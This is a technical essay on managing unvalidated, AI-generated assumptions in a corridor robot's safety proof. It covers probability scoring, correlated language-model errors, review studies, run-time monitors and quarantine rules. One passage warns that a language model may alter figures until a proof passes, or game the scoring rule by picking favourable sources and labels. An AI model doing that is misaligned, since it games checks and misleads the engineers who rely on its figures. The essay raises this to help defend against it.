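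An advocate of using validation status alone can respond that if fifty trials support a figure for a brake's performance, it should hardly matter who wrote it down. Weights based on origin may also become outdated when a developer releases a new language model, and they give people a motive to hide AI involvement, since an engineer could raise a number's score by entering it under her own name.

A calculation shows how far the two views really conflict. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds that an assumption is true by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often a true assumption passes the test than a false one. Suppose past records give an AI-written figure a probability of 0.6 and an engineer's figure 0.9, and both pass a test with a ratio of 20:

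- AI-written figure: odds of 1.5 become 30, a probability of 0.968.
- Engineer's figure: odds of 9 become 180, a probability of 0.994.

The gap shrinks from 0.3 to less than 0.03. With a weak test, say a ratio of 2, the figures would be 0.75 and 0.947, and origin would still matter. It is therefore better to start from the measured error rate of a narrowly defined process and let test results override it. Where nobody has measured the error rate, it is more honest to record "unknown" than a low number chosen because the author was a machine. The origin needs to stay in the record even after an assumption passes strong tests, because two assumptions from the same source may be wrong for the same reason.

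### Scores set by expert judgement

Engineers often have no error rates and ask experts for scores instead. In life-cycle assessment, which estimates a product's environmental effects from raw material to disposal, many analysts use a pedigree matrix that Bo Weidema and Marianne Wesnæs published in 1996. They score each figure from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) on five points: how reliable the source is, how complete the sample was, and how closely the data match the time, place and technology under study. For reliability, verified measurements get a 1, an expert's estimate a 4 and an unqualified estimate a 5. Unlike a single trust level, the matrix separates the quality of a source from its relevance to the case.

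The ecoinvent database turns these scores into uncertainty factors. Each score corresponds to a factor Uᵢ, and the combined factor is:

U = exp √[(ln U₁)² + (ln U₂)² + …]

The true value has about a 95 per cent probability of lying between the recorded figure divided by U and the figure multiplied by U. In an older version of the database, a reliability score of 5 had a factor of 1.5. If b's distance of 1.0 m scored 5 for reliability and 1 for everything else, and had no other uncertainty, its range would be 0.67 to 1.5 m. The robot needs 0.60 m to stop, so b would seem long enough. But if the assessor also gave b a 5 for technology, with a factor of 2, U would be about 2.23 and the range would start at 0.45 m, which is too short.

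The verdict would therefore depend on a judgement that experts could easily dispute. The original factors were also expert judgements, and Andreas Ciroth and colleagues later worked to replace them with factors estimated from data. The factors describe industrial processes such as emissions and energy use, and nobody has shown that they fit distances invented by a language model.

NASA-STD-7009, NASA's standard for models and simulations (current revision 7009B, 2024), includes a scale from 0 to 4 for rating the credibility of a simulation's results. One factor is input pedigree, which covers the data used to set up and run the model. At the lower levels, some of the inputs can be traced, if only informally, while at the higher levels all of them trace back to the real system or an accepted substitute, with acceptable accuracy. The standard treats the data used to build the model as a separate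 factor, alongside others such as verification and validation.

On such a scale, b would get a 0 or close to it, whether a person or a program made it up. The levels help a decision-maker see where a simulation is weak, but they are not probabilities. A 4 does not mean that an input is twice as likely to be right as one with a 2, and the levels can't be multiplied along a proof.

### A score for the corridor claim

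If a project does have probabilities, it can carry them through to the claim that the robot never hits anyone. The following scores are invented:

| Assumption | Probability that it is true | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| a: braking | 0.99 | Test dataset |
| b: distance | 0.6 | The language model's record on unsourced distances |
| c: speed | 1 | Taken as certain |
| d: reaction time | 0.95 | Manufacturer's datasheet |
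| e: interlock | 1 | Taken as certain |
| f: stop after power cut | 0.9 | Logged tests |

If the assumptions are independent, the probability that everything in a derivation is true is the product of its scores:

- Braking, abcd: 0.99 × 0.6 × 1 × 0.95 = 0.564
- Interlock, ef: 1 × 0.9 = 0.9

Adding these would give 1.464, which cannot be a probability, because the sum counts twice the cases where both derivations hold. The right calculation multiplies the chances that each derivation fails and subtracts the result from 1:

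1 − (1 − 0.564)(1 − 0.9) = 1 − 0.0436 = 0.956

The score for b has little influence on this result. The claim would score 0.934 if b were as low as 0.36, and 0.976 if b were as high as 0.81. The certainty of e matters more. An engineer stated e without giving evidence, and lowering its certainty to 0.8 reduces the interlock's score to 0.72 and the claim's to 0.878.

This formula works only because the two derivations share no assumptions. Suppose instead that a claim follows from x and y together, or from x and z together, and that each of the three has a probability of 0.9. Each derivation scores 0.81, and the formula would give 1 − 0.19² = 0.964. But both derivations fail if x is false, so the score cannot exceed 0.9. The correct figure is the probability of x times the probability that y or z is true, 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891. A verifier therefore has to work from the full list of derivations,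 because their separate scores do not show which assumptions they share.

### Bounds when the dependence is unknown

Independence is also an assumption about the world, and in the corridor it may well be false. Suppose the site description leaves out a doorway right beside the robot's path. Somebody could step out of it closer than 1.0 m to the robot, so b would be false. They could also reach the robot before the power cut stopped it, so f would be false too.

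Even if nobody knows how the assumptions depend on one another, their separate probabilities still limit the answer. Several assumptions can all be true together at most as often as the least probable of them. The chance that at least one is false is at most the sum of their separate chances of being false. For the braking derivation, these two rules give:

1 − (0.01 + 0.4 + 0 + 0.05) = 0.54 ≤ P(braking) ≤ 0.6

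For the interlock, both limits are 0.9, because e is certain and only f can fail.

The claim has support whenever at least one derivation holds. This is at least as probable as the stronger derivation alone, and at most as probable as the sum of the two, with a ceiling of 1:

0.9 ≤ P(at least one derivation holds) ≤ min(1, 0.6 + 0.9) = 1

The individual scores allow a result as low as 0.9 or as high as 1. It is 0.9 if the braking derivation fails whenever the interlock derivation does, as would happen if the hidden doorway were the only thing that could make f false. It is 1 if the braking derivation holds whenever the interlock derivation fails. These limits are often called Fréchet bounds.

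If the two derivations fail independently, the chance that neither holds is 4.4 per cent. Otherwise, it could be as high as 10 per cent, and in that worst case the braking derivation adds nothing to the interlock derivation. To claim a probability above 0.9 that at least one holds, the engineers need evidence that the two fail for different reasons, which a second set of scores would not provide.

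### Agreement between language models

Asking more language models probably adds less support for b than INDRA's way of combining sources implies, because models trained on similar text are likely to pick up the same conventions and the same errors. If three models each have a 40 per cent chance of being wrong and all answer 1.0 m, INDRA's method would give b a score of 1 − 0.4³ = 0.936. If all three would make the same mistake, the score should stay at 0.6.

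*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two language models gave the same answer when both were wrong, using 349 models on one set of tests and 71 on another. On the first set, every pair agreed more often than the 12.7 per cent expected from random choice. On the second, 97.5 per cent of pairs agreed more often than chance. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer or with the same basic design, and also between more accurate models. A project therefore cannot count on more accurate models to make more varied mistakes.

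In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, less than the best single model's 90.5 per cent. Yet for 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, so voting discarded knowledge that some models had.

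*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, with a mean of 0.77. If n equally accurate sources have a correlation of ρ between each pair's errors, their average is as precise as that of this many independent sources:

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, so asking all three is only slightly better than asking one. The paper quotes correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, and at 0.2 three people would be equivalent to about 2.1 independent ones. The comparison is rough because the human figures come from earlier research, not from the same 568 questions. An unlikely event also produces large errors for all forecasters at once, which raises the correlation even if they reasoned separately.

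Raw agreement can also mislead because some wrong answers are so common that nearly all models give them. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore compares each pair's agreement with what the other models' answers to the same question would predict. This correction matters more to someone studying why two models resemble each other than to an auditor, for whom agreement on a wrong distance is equally misleading whether it comes from shared training or the appeal of a round number.

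None of these studies concerned parameters for world models, and most used a fixed set of answers. Agreement on an open-ended figure such as 0.83 m would be stronger evidence than agreement on one of four options, because it would rarely happen by chance. But several models might choose a round figure such as 1.0 m because they lack information. A tape measurement or a scanner trial could also be wrong, but is unlikely to be wrong for the same reason as a language model, so its agreement with a model's figure would be much stronger evidence than another model's agreement.

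### Why the result is not a probability of safety

The figure of 0.956 is not a measured failure rate, because it combines scores that mean different things. The score for b is the language model's success rate on other corridors. The score for d may reflect how well somebody read a datasheet, and the score for f may reflect somebody's confidence in a test. If 0.956 were a calibrated probability, about 956 of every 1,000 comparable claims with that score would turn out to be true. Nobody has a thousand comparable corridors to check, and even a well-calibrated score for each assumption would not show whether the assumptions tend to fail together.

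An assumption's probability also has to cover the same period as the claim it supports. The claim that the robot *never* hits anyone requires the probability that the braking limit holds throughout the robot's working life, but test data usually give the share of individual stops in which the brakes perform as stated. A score of 0.99 per stop can't be used as the lifetime probability, because multiplying it over many stops brings the result towards 0.

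Past error rates may not apply either. Engineers arrived at 0.6 by checking ordinary guesses, but a language model that keeps changing a distance until the proof succeeds is no longer guessing in the ordinary way. This risk grows as a project puts more reward on high scores, because an AI system that can see the scoring rule can look for sources and labels that satisfy it.

The score can also be too low, because it estimates the chance that one of the known derivations has only true assumptions, and the claim can be true even if none does. For example, if somebody can appear 0.8 m away, b is false, but the robot still stops in 0.60 m and hits nobody. In the other direction, harms outside the model, such as the falling parcel, do not lower the score.

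For the corridor, a defensible range for the probability that at least one derivation holds is 0.9 to 1, provided that the interlock works as stated and the other scores are right. An engineer can test whether the interlock works as stated.

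## Choosing which assumptions people should check

Testing the interlock might take an engineer an hour. At that rate, checking all 2,000 components of a world model would take about a year, so a project has to choose which ones to check. Provenance records help with that choice only when combined with the proof.

### Narrowing the list

An assumption belongs on the shortlist if it meets three conditions:

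- Nobody has validated it.
- At least one derivation of the claim uses it.
- It could plausibly be wrong by enough to change the verdict.

The provenance record shows whether anybody has validated an assumption, and the claim's label lists the derivations that use that assumption. In the corridor model, the length of 40 metres has no source, but it doesn't need checking because no derivation uses it. People can check assumptions a and f later because tests support them, which leaves b, c, d and e to check first.

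Selecting assumptions by origin alone would give a worse list. A search for "AI generation" returns b, but also the harmless corridor length and d, which a datasheet supports. It misses e, the interlock assumption, which an engineer stated without evidence. Engineers still have to start from the hazard list to find omissions.

### How wrong an assumption has to be

Sensitivity analysis measures how far an input can move before the result changes. Assumption b gives a distance of 1.0 m, but the braking derivation requires only 0.60 m. An engineer should therefore look for places where a person could appear closer than 0.60 m, which is narrower and easier than confirming the language model's figure.

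The same calculation works for the other inputs. If everything else is as stated, the robot can travel at up to 1.64 m/s before it needs more than 1.0 m to stop. That speed is 37 per cent above the limit in c, while b can fall by 40 per cent. By this measure, c is slightly more fragile than b.

Changing one input at a time can miss combined errors. If the brakes slow the robot at only 1.5 m/s² and somebody appears 0.7 m away, each figure alone is well within its margin, but together they cause a collision because the robot needs 0.72 m to stop. A project with a larger model would vary several inputs at once, starting with those that share a source.

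### What a check is worth

Unlike margins, value-of-information analysis (a standard method in decision theory) accounts for how likely an error is and whether anyone would act on learning of it. In this analysis, a check has value only if some possible result would change a decision.

Suppose the robot's makers could fence off its lane, which would remove the hazard and cost 15 units. Without a fence they pay nothing if the braking derivation is sound, and 100 units on average if one of its figures is beyond the point where the proof fails. Let q be the probability that a particular figure is beyond that point, with the other figures correct. Without a check, the makers choose the cheaper option, at a cost of 15 or 100q. With a perfect check they build the fence only when they need it, at an average cost of 15q. The value of the check is the difference:

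min(15, 100q) − 15q

The probabilities and costs below are invented, and the table leaves out the interlock for now.

| Assumption | The braking proof fails if the true figure is | q | Value of a perfect check | Cost of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a: braking | below 0.95 m/s² | 0.001 | 0.09 | 2 (new braking trials) |
| b: distance | below 0.60 m | 0.2 | 12 | 1 (tape measure and scanner trials) |
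| c: speed | above 1.64 m/s | 0.03 | 2.55 | 0.1 (reading the controller's settings) |
| d: reaction time | above 0.53 s | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.5 (timing the robot) |

Checking b has the most value for any q between 0.1 and 0.5, so a rough estimate of the probability is good enough here. Checking c and d is also worth the effort, but running new braking trials is not. Reading the speed setting gives the most value for the effort involved, so somebody with ten minutes to spare should do that before getting the tape measure.

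With the interlock, however, checking b would be worth nothing. On the scores used earlier, the interlock's derivation holds with a probability of 0.9. Even if b turned out to be too short, the expected loss from going without a fence would be 0.1 × 100 = 10, which is still less than the cost of the fence. The makers would therefore go without the fence whatever the tape measure showed.

That conclusion depends on the two derivations failing independently. Suppose a hidden doorway beside the robot's path is the only thing that could make f false, and that it would also make b too short. The interlock then fails in half of the cases where b is too short (0.1 out of 0.2), and going without a fence in those cases results in a loss of 50. Checking b is now worth 10 − 3 = 7 units. An assumption with a backup can still be worth checking early if the same fact could make both fail.

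A safety team may reasonably refuse to put a price on an injury, but it can still rank assumptions by q and by how many derivations each would break if it were wrong. It can save the full calculation for close cases.

### What a random sample can show

A project might instead pick components at random and check those. Suppose engineers check 300 of the 2,000 components and find no errors. If the true error rate were p, the chance of such a clean result would be about (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is 5 per cent when p is about 1 per cent. The 95 per cent upper bound on the error rate is therefore about 1 per cent. (A handy approximation is 3/n for a clean sample of n.)

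At an error rate of 1 per cent, about 20 of the 2,000 components could still be wrong. A more exact calculation, which accounts for the share of the model sampled, gives 18, all among the 1,700 that nobody checked.

Proofs make this worse because they need many components to be right together. If a proof has a single derivation with 50 components, and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 per cent. If the errors are not independent, the chance could be anywhere from 1 to 50 per cent. To bring the 39 per cent figure below 5 per cent by sampling alone, the engineers would need about 2,900 checks that found no errors, which is more than the number of components in the model.

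Checking all 50 directly takes a sixth of the work of checking a random sample of 300, which would include only seven or eight of them on average. Sampling is better for measuring the error rate of a process, such as extracting figures from datasheets, and for spot-checking components that the records list as validated.

Provenance also helps engineers choose a better sample. If 100 of the 2,000 components are figures that a language model generated without a source, a random sample of 300 will include about 15 of them. Even if all 15 pass the check, the upper bound on that group's error rate is as high as 18 per cent. Engineers who know how each component was produced can sample the risky group more heavily and report its error rate separately.

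### Verifiers that pass their assumptions on

Many automatic program checkers take shortcuts, such as ignoring arithmetic overflow, where a result is too large for the computer's number format. The user sees no warnings and cannot tell which properties still need tests. Software engineers have built tools that direct checking towards what a proof did not establish.

Christakis, Müller and Wüstholz (2012), in *Collaborative Verification and Testing with Explicit Assumptions*, added two annotations to fix this. An *assumed* statement records a shortcut at the place in the program where the checker took it, and gives it a name. A *verified* attribute on a property P lists the named assumptions behind its proof. Later tools then have to establish only this:

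(all the assumptions of at least one proof hold) or P holds

For the corridor claim, that would be "a, b, c and d hold, or e and f hold, or the robot does not hit anyone". A test generator searches for a case that makes the whole statement false. If somebody appears at 0.8 m, b is false, but the whole statement is still true because the robot still stops. The search therefore concentrates on errors that matter to the claim, like the sensitivity analysis.

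In the paper's opening example, a short program should always return a negative number but has two faults, one from overflow and one that appears when both inputs are the same object. The static checker Clousot misses both. The test generator Pex finds only the second, but finds both once the program includes the annotations.

Christakis and colleagues then tried the method with modified versions of the verifier Dafny. With the annotations, Pex found an error in two further small programs that it had missed without them. On a list-handling class of about 270 lines, which they spent at most two hours trying to verify, the test suites were 58 to 66 per cent smaller than with Pex alone. They left large code bases to future work, so the evidence demonstrates the method but does not show how many errors it would find in practice. *Guiding Dynamic Symbolic Execution toward Unverified Program Executions*,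 a later paper by Christakis, Müller and Wüstholz, continues the work on steering test generation towards what a verifier has not covered.

Kanig, Chapman and colleagues (2014), in *Explicit Assumptions*, started from a much larger system, a real one that they could not name and called "Project X". Its user-interface program has 61,000 lines of SPARK and 26,000 lines of C. SPARK is a programming language for safety-critical software, and its proof tools cannot analyse the C code, so every call from SPARK to C rests on assumptions. The project team listed ten kinds of assumption and assigned each a method of checking. For example, generated code ensures that data types match, reviewers check that separate tasks do not interfere, and tests cover run-time errors. Kanig and colleagues report that this has been reliable, but that maintaining the paperwork takes a good deal of time and money.

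They proposed that verification tools produce the list themselves, as rules of the form

A₁ ∧ A₂ ∧ … ∧ Aₙ → C

where C is a claim and each A is an assumption. Simple queries on these rules can then show which unverified assumptions a claim rests on, what work remains, and which claims would suffer if an assumption turned out to be false. Their evaluation was a prototype for a coarser version and one procedure from Project X worked through by hand. They did not measure errors found or time saved.

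SPARK programmers can also add their own assumptions and give reasons for them. One example in the paper assumes that a counter never reaches its maximum because "system is rebooted every day". That is a claim about the world, like b, and running the program will not show whether somebody restarts the system each day. A world model consists largely of such claims, so people and measuring instruments have to do most of the checking.

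### How well people review formal statements

People do find errors that proofs miss. *AuXSpec* (2026), a project on translating programming problems into formal specifications, had people compare 300 formalised problems with their descriptions. The project confirmed errors in 22 of them (7.3 per cent), 21 of which the review found. Fourteen of the problems had errors in the specification itself. In nine of those, a theorem about the wrong specification had already been proved, and only the review revealed the mistake. Each theorem showed that a runnable version of the specification agreed with the formal one, which was true because both were wrong in the same way.

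It is harder to measure how many errors reviewers miss, because researchers have to know the right answers beforehand. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested 86 Python programmers. Each programmer saw ten functions, each with a postcondition (a statement that should be true when the function finishes) written by a language model. Half of the postconditions were wrong. The programmers recognised 74 per cent of the correct ones but only 49 per cent of the incorrect ones, about the rate expected from guessing. Their confidence was close to 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong.

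One function returns the elements that two lists have in common, without repeats. Its incorrect postcondition fails only when the first list contains a repeated element, and just 10 per cent of the programmers who saw it noticed the error. Programmers took an average of 123 seconds to catch a wrong postcondition and 97 seconds to accept one. Neither years of experience nor practice in writing postconditions predicted accuracy.

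Explanations in ordinary language did not help overall. Those that left out one of the postcondition's conditions lowered accuracy compared with exact explanations and raised confidence compared with no explanation. A language model that writes b could easily add a comment such as "minimum distance for a typical service corridor", which might make an engineer more comfortable without giving her anything to check.

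The main result is exploratory because the experiment was designed to test the comments. The experiment used older language models, and its error rate of one half is far higher than most reviewers will encounter. It also used programs, where a reviewer can work out the answer by reading the page. She cannot do this for b, so a desk review of world-model assumptions may well go worse.

If reviewers of a world model also caught only 49 per cent of errors, finding none in a sample of 300 components would be compatible with an error rate of about 2 per cent, or about 40 wrong components among 2,000. The chance of at least one error in the 50-component proof would rise from 39 to about 64 per cent.

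Studies that ask people to rate specifications report more favourable results. In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 graduate students rated AI-written specifications about as highly as the reference versions. Ten participants in *From Law to Gherkin* (2025) also gave high ratings to specifications that language models had written from food-safety regulations, although their comments mentioned omitted clauses and invented details. A high rating is evidence that a specification reads well. Mechanical tests can expose errors that expert readers miss. In an evaluation described in *Intent Formalization* (2026), such tests exposed five faulty specifications that human labelling had missed. The equivalent for b is to have the solver produce a concrete case, such as a person stepping out exactly 1.0 m ahead, and ask an engineer whether anyone could step out closer than that.

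### Whether source labels help

Reviewers say they treat AI-written work more strictly. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners who review code, and 61 per cent reported demanding more evidence for AI-written changes. While doubts remained, 44 per cent said they would block an AI-written change, compared with 19 per cent for a human-written one.

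Experiments disagree about whether labelling code as AI-written changes how people review it. In the laboratory study *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (2024), developers who knew that a language model had written the code checked and repaired it better. They also searched through it more and seemed to have a higher mental workload. The study had only 28 participants, all students. *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026) reports a larger experiment in which 385 participants accepted or rejected a proposed change labelled as human or AI work. The label had no statistically supported effect, but complexity did. People accepted more incorrect changes when the code was complicated.

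Both results could be right because the tasks differ. Repairing code gives people time and a reason to use a warning, whereas accepting a suggestion takes one click. The larger study is the better guide to quick approvals, and it suggests that a project would gain more from splitting complicated components than from adding an "AI" label. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) adds that people may stop noticing a label when nearly every change carries it, as would happen in most AI-written world models. "No source found" is rarer than "AI generation", and engineers can also see from it what to do next.

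Naming a source can cause over-reliance as well as prevent it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people put their own questions to a chatbot and rate their trust in the answers. Participants trusted answers more when they had citations, even if these were random links from other people's questions, though relevant links raised trust more. Participants checked citations in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, just under 10 per cent, and hovering over a citation to see its address counted as checking.

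People who do read the sources benefit. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) first reports a study of 16 people using ChatGPT. In 11 cases, someone reached the right answer even though ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and in seven of those the person had checked sources. But in four of the 30 cases where people checked sources, they still ended up with ChatGPT's wrong answer. In the paper's larger experiment, with 308 participants, sources made people rely less on wrong answers, while explanations made them rely more on both right and wrong answers.

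Both studies concerned a chatbot's answers to general questions, where much less is at stake than in a safety review, but they still suggest how to present a provenance record. For d, a citation alone, such as "datasheet, page 4", would probably raise the engineer's trust in the figure of 0.2 seconds whether or not page 4 supported it. The tool could instead show the datasheet's sentence beside the figure, require her to enter what she read there, and hold back the language model's explanation until she has given her verdict.

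### When the reviewer is another AI system

AI systems can read all 2,000 components, so they are useful for a first pass. *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications* (2026) tested language models on detecting errors in AI-written specifications and found that they caught most of the problem cases but were not reliable enough to make the final decision.

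A second model's agreement adds little evidence because language models often make the same mistakes. Suppose another model labels the distance in b long enough 90 per cent of the time when the distance is long enough and 80 per cent of the time when it is not. If the model does so, the probability that b is long enough rises from 0.8 to 0.82. If it does not, the probability falls to 0.67. With the interlock left out, the fence is cheaper in both cases, so the second opinion would not change the choice and is worth nothing.

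Better information can make an AI reviewer far more useful. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes small experiments in which AI systems reviewed functions that each had one planted bug and no specification. Detection ranged from 0 to 100 per cent, depending on how much specialist knowledge the bug required, and the range was the same for a panel of four models from three families. One function used the wrong method of interpolating rates, and all five reviews of it raised some other issue and declared the code correct. Some functions accidentally included a comment stating the relevant convention, which gave the reviewer a specification to compare with the code.

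An independent check of b therefore needs evidence that the language model did not have when it wrote the figure, such as a floor plan, a laser scan of the corridor or logs from scanner trials. The reviewer should estimate the distance before seeing the 1.0 m figure, and the record should state what the reviewer examined and what result would have counted against b. If an AI system reads the floor plan and finds a doorway 0.5 m from the robot's path, an engineer can measure that distance on site.

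## Setting unvalidated assumptions aside and proving the claim again

Until somebody measures the corridor, the robot's makers have to decide how much their safety claim may rely on assumption b. The strictest form of quarantine deletes b from the model. Milder forms keep part of it, under conditions that protect the claim if the language model's guess is wrong.

| Form of quarantine | What happens to b | What the makers can claim |
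|---|---|---|
| Deletion | b leaves the model | The robot never hits anyone if e and f hold |
| Weaker bound | A distance that evidence supports, at least 0.60 m, replaces b | The robot never hits anyone, by either derivation |
| Conditional claim | b becomes a condition inside the claim | The brakes prevent a hit if nobody first appears closer than 0.60 m |
| Run-time monitor | b stays, but a device checks it while the robot drives | The robot never hits anyone if the monitor gives warning in time |

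### Deleting, weakening or stating the condition

If the makers delete b, the braking derivation fails, but the claim still follows from {e, f}, as its stored label shows. A new proof search might find further derivations.

Suppose the makers then learn that the tests behind f used an empty robot, and that a loaded one takes longer to stop. Those tests no longer support f for normal use. If the makers set f aside as well, they can no longer derive the claim from the remaining assumptions. They should then report that the claim is unproved, not that the robot is unsafe, because the robot may still always stop in time.

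The makers can keep the braking derivation by using a weaker bound that evidence supports. The robot needs up to 0.60 m to stop, so they can weaken b to 0.60 m and no further. If tape measurements and scanner trials support 0.8 m, that figure replaces the language model's 1.0 m and the proof succeeds. Writing 0.60 m into the model just because the proof requires it would be another guess, though one more likely to be true than 1.0 m.

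If the measurements support only 0.5 m, the makers can't control where people step out, but they can lower the robot's speed limit from 1.2 to 1.06 m/s. This restores the proof because the robot's stopping distance at speed v is 0.2v + v²/4, which stays below 0.5 m up to about 1.06 m/s.

The conditional form needs no measurement. If a, b, c and d prove the claim, then a, c and d alone prove "if b, then the claim". This requires no extra work from the verifier, but the makers have no assurance about their own corridor until somebody establishes b. The conditional form is most useful when another party can establish b. For example, a hospital that buys the robot could measure its own corridors and check the condition at each site. The risk is that someone repeats the claim without the condition in a brochure or a later safety argument.

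### Checking the model while the system runs

A monitor compares the model with what happens during operation and triggers a safe response when the two disagree. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) presents a way to derive such monitors from safety proofs for hybrid systems, in which a computer makes discrete decisions about a continuous physical process. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) illustrates the need for monitors with the example of a verified model of a bouncing ball, which would not make a real car safer if it were renamed "car".

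Mitsch and Platzer's running example is a water tank that must not overflow. The tank holds at most m litres and now contains x. A controller sets the flow f, in litres per second, and runs again after at most ε seconds. It must obey this rule:

−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε

The upper limit ensures that the tank cannot fill up before the controller runs again. The proof also assumes that the level changes at exactly the flow rate f, so that after t seconds it has gone from x to x + ft. ModelPlex checks the controller and the physics with three monitors. In an invented example, a 100-litre tank contains 98 litres and ε = 4 seconds, so the highest permitted inflow is 0.5 litres per second.

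- The controller monitor checks each command before it reaches the valves. If the controller asks for 0.8, the monitor substitutes an action that the proof has shown to be safe.
- The model monitor checks whether the model can explain the latest change. If the controller chose 0.25 but the level rose to 99.6 in four seconds instead of 99, water is coming in from somewhere else, and the monitor triggers the safe response.
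- The prediction monitor checks what could happen before the next reading if reality departs from the model by a limited amount. If up to 0.3 litres per second of extra water might flow in, a command of 0.25 could bring the level to 100.2, so the monitor rejects it beforehand.

A monitor for the safety condition itself would be simpler, but would sound the alarm only when the tank overflows, which is too late. Deriving the right checks by hand is error-prone, so ModelPlex uses a theorem prover. The prover tries to show that the model permits a step from one observed state to the next, and the conditions it cannot establish in advance become the monitor. Mitsch and Platzer derived monitors this way for earlier models of cars, trains and a ground robot.

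They prove that if a run starts in a permitted state and every observed step passes the model monitor, the current state is safe. Guaranteeing safety until the next reading requires the prediction monitor and a known limit on how far the physics can depart from the model. Without such a limit, the monitors still detect deviations at each reading, but the response to them is not guaranteed to keep the system safe. Somebody therefore has to validate the limit, because a language model's guess at it would be another unvalidated assumption.

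In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) extended the chain of proof to the executable controller. The proof still assumes that the physical environment matches the model, and verified monitors check this assumption at run time. The team evaluated the result on commodity robot hardware.

In the corridor, a controller monitor suits assumption c, because software can check each speed command before it reaches the motor. Assumption b is harder to monitor. If the scanner detects somebody 0.4 m ahead, b is false, but the robot may need 0.60 m to stop. The monitor therefore has to watch for an earlier sign, such as the distance to the nearest spot the scanner cannot see. If a corner hides a doorway 0.4 m ahead, the robot must already have slowed to about 0.92 m/s to stop within that distance.

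This replaces the guess about the corridor with an assumption that the scanner can identify the areas it cannot detect. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends ModelPlex to systems that sensors can only partly observe, which is the robot's situation at a corner.

The safe response, braking, also rests on assumptions. It depends on a and d, so it offers no protection if worn brakes are first discovered during an emergency stop. Measuring the deceleration at every routine stop would reveal the wear earlier. These measurements also provide evidence about the model, and Mitsch and Platzer treat frequent violations as a sign that the model should be revised.

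### When deletion makes a model look safer

A safety proof covers every behaviour that the model allows, and an assumption such as b rules some behaviours out. Without b, people may step out at any distance, so the model allows everything it allowed before and more. A claim that can still be proved without b is stronger, because it holds for more behaviours. It is also easier to apply. By Mitsch and Platzer's criterion, a proof applies to a real system if the system reaches only states that the model can reach, and a model that allows more behaviours is more likely to include what the system does.

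Hazards have the opposite effect, because they add behaviours. Suppose a language model proposes, without a source, that the floor may be wet. As in the earlier causal model, the robot then needs up to 1.04 m to stop, more than the 1.0 m in b, so the braking proof fails. A tool that deletes every unvalidated AI-written component would delete the wet floor. The stopping distance would return to 0.60 m and the proof would succeed, even though the cleaners still mop the corridor and the floor may be wet. Treating a hazard as absent because it is unvalidated is the same mistake as treating a door as locked because the database doesn't list it.

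A tool can prevent this with one rule: quarantine may add behaviours to a model but never remove them. If T is the old transition relation and T′ the new one, the tool has to prove

T(s, s′) ⇒ T′(s, s′)

and the same for the initial conditions. A solver does this by looking for a step that the old model allows and the new one forbids. After the deletion of b it finds none. After the deletion of the wet floor it finds a robot braking on a wet floor, and the tool refuses the change. The same test accepts a weakening of b from 1.0 to 0.60 m and rejects a tightening to 1.2 m.

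Engineers need evidence before they can use a restriction to support a safety claim, and they also need evidence before they can remove a hazard. A language model that invents hazards can therefore block a proof or make the robot too slow for anyone to want. Engineers have to spend time disproving the invented hazards, but these errors do not create a false assurance of safety.

The rule applies to claims that something never happens. A claim that something can happen, such as "The robot can reach its charger", requires only one suitable behaviour, so adding behaviours makes it easier to prove. If quarantine deletes an unvalidated wall from the map, the model may gain a route that does not exist. For claims that something can happen, the test has to run in the other direction, from T′ to T. A project that makes both kinds of claim may need two quarantined versions of its model.

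### Ranges in place of unvalidated probabilities

Probabilities have to be handled differently. A Markov chain is a model with a set of states and a fixed probability for each move between them. The probabilities of the moves out of a state, including staying put, must add up to 1, so a tool cannot simply delete one. Setting it to zero instead may remove a hazard from the model.

An interval Markov chain instead gives a range for each transition probability. *Parametric Verification* (2019) notes that choosing a value from one range restricts the values available for the other transitions out of the same state, because their probabilities must still sum to 1.

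As a case with two states, suppose the corridor's interlock is either working or out of order. A language model has written, without a source, that a working interlock fails on any given day with probability 0.001. Engineers inspect it every 30 days and repair it if necessary, and a failed interlock stays out of order until then. The makers require that the probability of its being out of order never exceeds 5 per cent. It is highest just before an inspection, when it equals

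1 − (1 − p)³⁰

where p is the daily probability of failure. Suppose that records for similar door sensors support only a range for p, from 0.0001 to 0.01.

| Daily probability of failure | Probability of being out of order after 30 days | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001, the language model's figure | 3.0 per cent | Met |
| 0.0001 to 0.01, the supported range | 0.3 to 26 per cent | Not met in the worst case |

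If p is 0.01, the probability of staying in the working state is 0.99, and the probability that the interlock survives 30 days is only 0.74. The requirement holds only for values of p up to about 0.0017, so the language model's figure has little room for error. Showing by testing that p is within this limit would take about 1,800 days of operation without a failure, for instance 60 interlocks for 30 days each. An easier solution is to inspect every five days, which keeps the probability of failure below 5 per cent even in the worst case.

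Verification tools already support such ranges. According to *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024), a modeller using PRISM can write [0.85, 0.95] instead of a single probability, and the tool computes the worst and best cases over all values in the range. *Robust Probabilistic Temporal Logics* (2023) warns that verification results are often highly sensitive to changes in transition probabilities, so even a small unsupported change can reverse a verdict.

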